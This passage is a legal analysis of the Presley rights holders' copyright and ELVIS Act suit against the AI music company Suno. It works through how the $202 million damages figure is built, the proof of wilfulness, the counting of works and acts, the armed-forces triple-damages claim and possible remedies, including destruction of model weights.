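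The voice claims are most at risk on tracks that began with an upload. If a user uploaded a Presley record and the output kept some of his original singing, the track would resemble the Lopez song. Suno's lack of a licence wouldn't save the voice claim, because in *Jules Jordan Video v. 144942 Canada* (2010) the Ninth Circuit held that copyright law displaced an actor's publicity claim even against people who sold counterfeit DVDs of his performances. So the more literally a track copies Presley's recorded voice, the weaker the Presley group's claim and the stronger Sony's. For the output made from a saved Voice called "Elvis", whether copyright law displaces the voice claim could depend on whether the system replayed the file or only imitated it.

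If copyright law preempted the voice claims, the greatest effect would be on the 72 added recordings of unlisted songs, which make up 44% of all the exhibits. Those recordings would then serve only as evidence of wilfulness.

### Voice clones in New York and a bill in Congress

*Lehrman v. Lovo*, a New York case about AI voice cloning, supports the same division between copyright and publicity law. Two voice actors recorded scripts for people who, they say, misled them about the purpose, and later found that Lovo was selling clones of their voices under other names. They sued under trademark and copyright law and New York's publicity and consumer-protection laws (Fredrikson, 2025). They alleged that Lovo's users had made more than seven million voice-overs, according to Sheppard Mullin.

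In July 2025 the judge in the Lovo case dismissed the trademark claims and held that voice clones that merely sound like the actors don't infringe the copyright in the actors' recordings. He let the publicity claims continue. The Presley plaintiffs need that result because it treats voice imitation as a matter copyright law leaves to the states. But Lovo allegedly set out to clone the voices of two particular people and sold the results as products, so the ruling offers little guidance on a general music generator whose users sometimes get a voice like Elvis's.

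Congress could settle part of this by passing the NO FAKES Act, which would create a federal right against unauthorised digital replicas of a person's voice or likeness. But the version reintroduced in April 2025 probably wouldn't change the Presley case much, because it covers only conduct after it becomes law. It would also displace many state laws on digital replicas, but not those in force on 2 January 2025, such as the ELVIS Act, which took effect six months earlier.

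## How is the figure of $202 million reached, and how much could be recovered?

The plaintiffs reach three quarters of the $202 million by multiplying 859 works by the maximum federal law allows for each kind of violation. The remaining quarter is their own estimate for the voice claims, which Fox Rothschild quotes as "believed to exceed $50 million".

| Claim | Calculation | Amount |
|---|---|---|
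| Copyright infringement | 859 × $150,000 | $128,850,000 |
| Circumvention | 859 × $2,500 | $2,147,500 |
| Removed credits | 859 × $25,000 | $21,475,000 |
| ELVIS Act | The plaintiffs' estimate | More than $50,000,000 |
| Total | | More than $202,472,500 |

The same lawyers use the same formula in their other cases. NetNewsLedger reports copyright damages of $40.35 million for Eminem's 269 compositions, which is $150,000 each. Fox Rothschild reports $48.6 million for the 274 Presley songs in the Anthropic suit, which is the total when all three federal rates are applied to each song.

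### Why the new recordings don't change the total

Adding the 114 recordings did not increase the amount claimed. The Los Angeles Times reported in early November that damages could exceed $50 million, and headlines after the amendment said $200 million, but the lower figure covers only the voice claims. The original complaint already sought the other sums.

The plaintiffs are asking for statutory damages, which fall within a range set by law and which a plaintiff can choose instead of proving what it lost. Section 504 of the U.S. Code (2025) allows one such award for each work. According to the congressional report printed with it, the infringer of a single work owes a single amount "no matter how many acts of infringement are involved". If Suno's users made 1,000 copies of "Can't Help Falling in Love", the owners would get one award, which any co-owners would have to share.

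The plaintiffs also cannot collect once for training on a song and again for an output that repeats it. If they win the training claim for all 859 works, the output claim does not raise the maximum.

The new recordings could affect how much the plaintiffs recover if the court finds that the training was fair use but the outputs were not. The plaintiffs could then recover only for songs with an infringing output. At most 92 listed songs appear in the exhibits, so the maximum would fall to $13.8 million. Up to 42 of those songs come from the amendment, which could add up to $6.3 million.

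### The range for each song

Statutory damages for copyright infringement normally range from $750 to $30,000 a work, with a maximum of $150,000 if the infringement was wilful. Without proof of wilfulness, the plaintiffs could recover at most $25.77 million for copyright infringement, so just over half of the $202 million depends on that proof.

The lowest possible awards for all 859 works are much smaller:

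- $644,250 for infringement, at $750 a work
- $171,800 for circumvention, at $200 a work
- $2,147,500 for removed credits, at $2,500 a work.

These come to $2,963,550 before any damages for the voice. Nearly three quarters of that sum depends on the claim about credits, which is probably the weakest of the three. Without that claim, the minimum is $816,050.

Even these amounts assume that the plaintiffs win on every work. A court can also reduce the copyright minimum to $200 a work if the infringer had no reason to believe it was infringing. Suno would struggle to show that, because it must have known that most commercial music is under copyright.

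#### Proving wilfulness

The plaintiffs have to prove wilfulness. In the Ninth Circuit, they can do this by showing that Suno knew it was infringing, or that it recklessly disregarded or wilfully ignored their rights. Carelessness isn't enough. In *Erickson Productions v. Kast* (2019), the appeals court threw out a finding of wilfulness because the trial judge had told jurors it was enough that the defendant "should have known" about the infringement.

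Suno's most promising answer to the allegation of wilfulness is that it reasonably believed training was fair use. The Ninth Circuit held in *Evergreen Safety Council v. RSA Network* (2012) that someone who keeps using a work after a complaint doesn't act wilfully if they reasonably and honestly believe they aren't infringing. Judge Alsup's ruling for Anthropic on lawfully acquired books makes such a belief look more reasonable, but Suno launched its first music model two years before that ruling. The belief is also easier to defend for training than for giving users complete copies of songs.

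Another plaintiff, Poseidon Wave Media, cites remarks by Antonio Rodriguez, whose firm, Matrix Partners, invested early in Suno. Music Business Worldwide reports that he called defending lawsuits from labels "the risk we had to underwrite", and said he probably wouldn't have invested if Suno had already had deals with labels. The Presley plaintiffs could use the same remarks. They show that an investor expected lawsuits, but a company can expect to be sued and still think it will win. Internal messages in which employees discussed whether they needed licences would be much better evidence.

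The plaintiffs also treat Suno's later licensing deals as evidence of a plan to infringe first and pay later. This evidence is weaker, because a company may buy a licence to end a dispute or get better data without thinking its earlier conduct was illegal.

In the Anthropic case, many of the same plaintiffs argue that adding filters after being caught, while knowing they don't work, is a sign of wilfulness. That argument needs proof of what the company knew about the filters. Otherwise a court would be punishing a company for trying to fix a problem and doing it badly.

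#### Who picks the number?

The statute leaves the amount to what "the court considers just", but either side can insist that a jury set it. The Supreme Court decided this in *Feltner v. Columbia Pictures Television* (1998), a case about 440 television episodes that a broadcaster had shown without a valid licence. A judge had awarded $20,000 an episode. The broadcaster won the right to a jury, which then awarded $72,000 an episode, or $31.68 million in total.

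Jurors can choose any figure in the range, even if they find the infringement wilful. In *Sony BMG v. Tenenbaum*, a jury in Boston awarded $22,500 a song against a student who had shared 30 songs online, and an appeals court upheld the award in 2013.

Settlements can be far lower than the maximum. Anthropic agreed to pay $1.5 billion in *Bartz*, which is about $3,000 a work according to the gossip site Celebitchy's *Elvis Presley’s rights holders sue Anthropic for using his music*. Those figures imply about 500,000 books. At $150,000 each, the maximum would have been $75 billion, and the settlement was about 2% of that.

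The table applies these rates to the 859 compositions:

| Amount per work | Where the rate comes from | Total for 859 works |
|---|---|---|
| $750 | Statutory minimum | $644,250 |
| $3,000 | *Bartz* settlement | $2.58 million |
| $22,500 | *Tenenbaum* verdict | $19.33 million |
| $30,000 | Ceiling without wilfulness | $25.77 million |
| $72,000 | Verdict after *Feltner* | $61.85 million |
| $150,000 | Ceiling with wilfulness | $128.85 million |

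None of these cases is a close match. *Bartz* was a settlement over pirated books, reached after Alsup had ruled that the training itself was fair use. The Presley list includes some of the best-known songs in the world, whose owners could reasonably demand more than the owner of an average book. But it also includes works that few people have heard of, and a jury needn't award the same amount for every song.

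### Which songs qualify?

Fox Rothschild notes that owners can generally claim statutory damages only if they registered the song with the US Copyright Office before the infringement began. If 50 of the 859 works were not registered in time, the maximum would fall by $7.5 million. Their owners could still sue for actual losses and Suno's profits, but would have to prove those losses and produce evidence of Suno's revenue.

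This is probably a small problem for Presley's early hits. They needed renewal to stay in copyright, and owners couldn't renew a song that nobody had registered. Later songs are more likely to lack registration, because Congress made their renewal automatic.

Suno could also try to reduce the number of works by grouping songs. The statute counts all parts of a compilation as one work, and in *Bryant v. Media Right Productions* (2010) the federal appeals court in New York allowed only one award for each album. The Ninth Circuit, which includes California, instead considers whether each part has independent economic value. A song that film producers can license separately does, so this argument is unlikely to succeed there.

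### Counting acts of circumvention

The plaintiffs count circumvention by song, but the U.S. Code's *Civil remedies* sets damages of $200 to $2,500 "per act of circumvention, device, product, component, offer, or performance of service", not per song.

Counting acts could raise or lower the total. If Suno ripped ten recordings of each composition from YouTube, and each download counted as an act, the maximum for the 8,590 acts would be $21.475 million, ten times what the plaintiffs seek. If the records showed only 300 downloads of their songs, the maximum would be $750,000. If a court counted the downloading program as one device, however many files it fetched, the award could be trivial.

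Two cases cited by the law firm Vondran Legal support counting each violation separately. In one, the court allowed an award for each prepaid phone the defendants had altered. In the other, *Stockwire v. Lebed* (2008), a Florida court counted damages by act of circumvention and awarded a total of $2,357,200, which would be 11,786 acts at the $200 minimum. Neither decision binds the California court, and phones are easier to count than the steps of an automated download.

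The credits claim has a similar difficulty, because the statute allows $2,500 to $25,000 for "each violation" and doesn't mention works. Suno could argue that there was only one violation, because it made one decision about how to process all its files, while the plaintiffs could argue that every stripped file was a violation. Counting one violation per song is a compromise between those positions, but it isn't obviously right.

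### Where could $50 million for a voice come from?

Under the ELVIS Act, a winning plaintiff can recover actual damages, plus any profits from the violation that those damages don't already cover (*Tenn. Code § 47-25-1106*). The Act doesn't set a fixed amount per track, so the plaintiffs have to prove the $50 million. The press and law-firm reports don't show how that figure was calculated.

Lost streaming income would fall far short of $202 million. At an assumed half a cent a play, the 125,000 plays of "Elvis in The Jailhouse Rock" would be worth $625. At that rate, reaching $50 million would take 10 billion plays.

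A lost licence fee is more plausible. The plaintiffs could claim the fee Suno would have had to pay for permission to offer Presley's voice to its users, and use Authentic's existing deals as evidence of the price. Suno's agreement with Warner is a natural comparison, since it lets Warner artists choose to license their voices. But the Los Angeles Times' *Warner Music Group settles lawsuit with AI firm Suno* (2025) reports that Warner wouldn't disclose the financial terms, so the plaintiffs would need a court order to see them.

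The plaintiffs could instead seek Suno's profits. If its 2 million subscribers each paid a hypothetical $100 a year, Suno would take in $200 million a year, and $50 million would be a quarter of that. Nothing in the reports suggests that a quarter of Suno's customers subscribe to imitate Presley. Profit would also be lower than revenue, and a young company that spends heavily on computing may have none. Suno's $5.4 billion valuation is based on what investors think it may earn in future, so it doesn't show that Suno has profits to recover now.

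The musicians in the Isbell case, who make similar claims, named no damages figure, according to Music Business Worldwide. They said only that the total exceeds $5 million, the threshold for bringing such a class action in federal court.

Some of the money may also overlap. A user who pays for a track like A-5 gets both the composition and the voice, and a court shouldn't make Suno give up the same profit twice. The Tennessee remedies are in addition to others, but that doesn't mean plaintiffs can recover twice for the same loss. The overlap is harder to identify with statutory damages because they don't correspond to a measured loss. IBTimes UK notes that the court has not decided whether the plaintiffs can add all the sums together.

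### Elvis Presley's Army service

The plaintiffs want the court to triple the voice damages because Presley served in the US Army. He was drafted in 1958 and spent two years on active duty. Tripling the $50 million would add $100 million and bring the total to $302,472,500.

The plaintiffs rely on a clause that allows triple damages and attorney fees against a person who "knowingly uses or infringes the rights of a member of the armed forces". The definition of a member covers anyone who belongs to the US military, and covers reservists and Tennessee National Guard members only if the person is on active service or "was called into" it.

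The clause probably covers a voice, even though Tennessee added it in 2009 (Day on Torts, *New Tennessee Legislation of Interest to Tort Lawyers*), 15 years before the law protected voices. It refers to a person's "rights" without listing them, and the 2024 amendment added the voice to those rights.

It is less certain that the clause covers Presley. His death alone doesn't rule it out, because the statute defines an individual as a human being "living or dead" (Right of Publicity Roadmap, *Redline Elvis Act*, 2024). The harder problem is that he left the Army long before he died. The clause refers to a member, not a former member or a veteran, and no one would normally describe Presley as a member of the armed forces in 2026.

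The plaintiffs can point to the past tense of "was called into". But those words seem to describe reservists and Guard members whom the government has called up, and the person must still be "a member" of such a unit.

Legislators may have written the clause with soldiers killed in service in mind, which would explain how it can protect the dead without covering every veteran. In 2008, the year before they wrote it, a Tennessee couple sued a seller of anti-war T-shirts that listed their son among the soldiers killed in Iraq. A soldier who dies in service is still a member of the armed forces at death, but Presley was a civilian for most of his last two decades.

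It is also unclear whether the plaintiffs can collect the triple award. The clause gives it to "an individual", and Right of Publicity Roadmap describes the recipients as "prevailing members of the armed forces", but the plaintiffs are companies that hold rights Presley once had. They can argue that the ordinary damages clause also refers to an individual, and that the right would be worth little to a buyer who couldn't recover anything. That argument is good for ordinary damages but less persuasive for a special benefit that the legislature gave to soldiers.

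The request for triple damages will therefore probably fail.

### The labels are asking for far more

Universal, Sony and Warner named 560 recordings in their first suit against Suno. Damages for those recordings would total $84 million at the maximum rate. Warner later settled. In May 2026, Universal and Sony asked to add 61,026 recordings, which would have raised the maximum by $9.15 billion.

In the parallel case against Udio, a New York judge refused a similar request from Sony to add 30,442 recordings. Music Business Worldwide quotes him as saying that the labels could seek damages for all their works, but that "there is no requirement that it be done in this lawsuit". On 18 August, Judge Saylor also refused the addition in Suno's case but suggested a separate suit, according to PayAuthors. The labels filed one a month later over 60,202 recordings, and damages for infringement alone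 could reach $9.03 billion.

That is about 70 times the copyright damages in the Presley case and more than Suno's valuation. A court is unlikely to award it, because statutory damages can violate the Constitution if they are wholly out of proportion to the offence, and a company would settle or go bankrupt long before that point. The size of a claim depends heavily on how many recordings it lists. The labels' maximum rose more than a hundredfold because access to Suno's training data let them name more recordings.

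The labels' claims could also limit what the Presley plaintiffs collect. A $202 million judgment would be less than 4% of Suno's valuation, but if Suno also owed billions to Universal and Sony, it might be unable to pay all its creditors in full.

### What the plaintiffs want besides money

The plaintiffs want an injunction against further infringement, but winning wouldn't automatically get them one. Under *eBay v. MercExchange* (2006), federal courts consider whether the plaintiff has suffered harm that money can't repair, how an order would affect each side, and the public interest. To defeat fair use, the plaintiffs argue that a working market for training licences exists, but if it does, a court could order Suno to pay the market price instead of granting an injunction. They have a better argument for an injunction covering Presley's voice, because his representatives may not want to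 license an imitation at any price.

A narrow order could require Suno to take down the identified tracks and check new ones against the 859 compositions and Presley's voice. That would be difficult to do perfectly, but Suno could keep operating.

The plaintiffs want an accounting of Suno's training data, which would show which works Suno used and perhaps how it got them. Suno will probably have to disclose much of this during the case anyway, though it may ask the court to keep the details secret.

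#### Could a court order Suno to destroy a model?

The Copyright Act lets a court order, as part of a final judgment, the "destruction or other reasonable disposition" of infringing copies and of other articles "by means of which such copies or phonorecords may be reproduced". The second category could be important if the court decides that the weights are not themselves copies of the songs. The plaintiffs can still argue that Suno uses the weights to reproduce songs, much as a record factory uses a master.

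Courts can choose whether to use this power, however. Congress added the phrase "other reasonable disposition" so that they could avoid needless waste. The law firm Fox Rothschild calls an order covering model weights "a remarkable remedy" in its analysis of the Anthropic case, where the plaintiffs make the same request.

Suno would have a strong argument about proportion, because it trained its older models on tens of millions of recordings. Even if the data included 100 recordings of each of the 859 compositions, those recordings would be less than 0.5% of the total. A judge might prefer to order filters, a licence fee or removal of the songs from future training sets. The plaintiffs could reply that Suno created the difficulty by mixing their songs with everything else.

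The effect would also depend on which model the order covered. Suno has already replaced its older models, so destroying them would do it little harm, and it may have to keep them as evidence until the lawsuits end. An order against v6 would be far more serious. To get one, the plaintiffs would probably have to prove that v6 can reproduce their songs or that Suno infringed their copyrights in making it. Suno says it trained v6 on licensed music.
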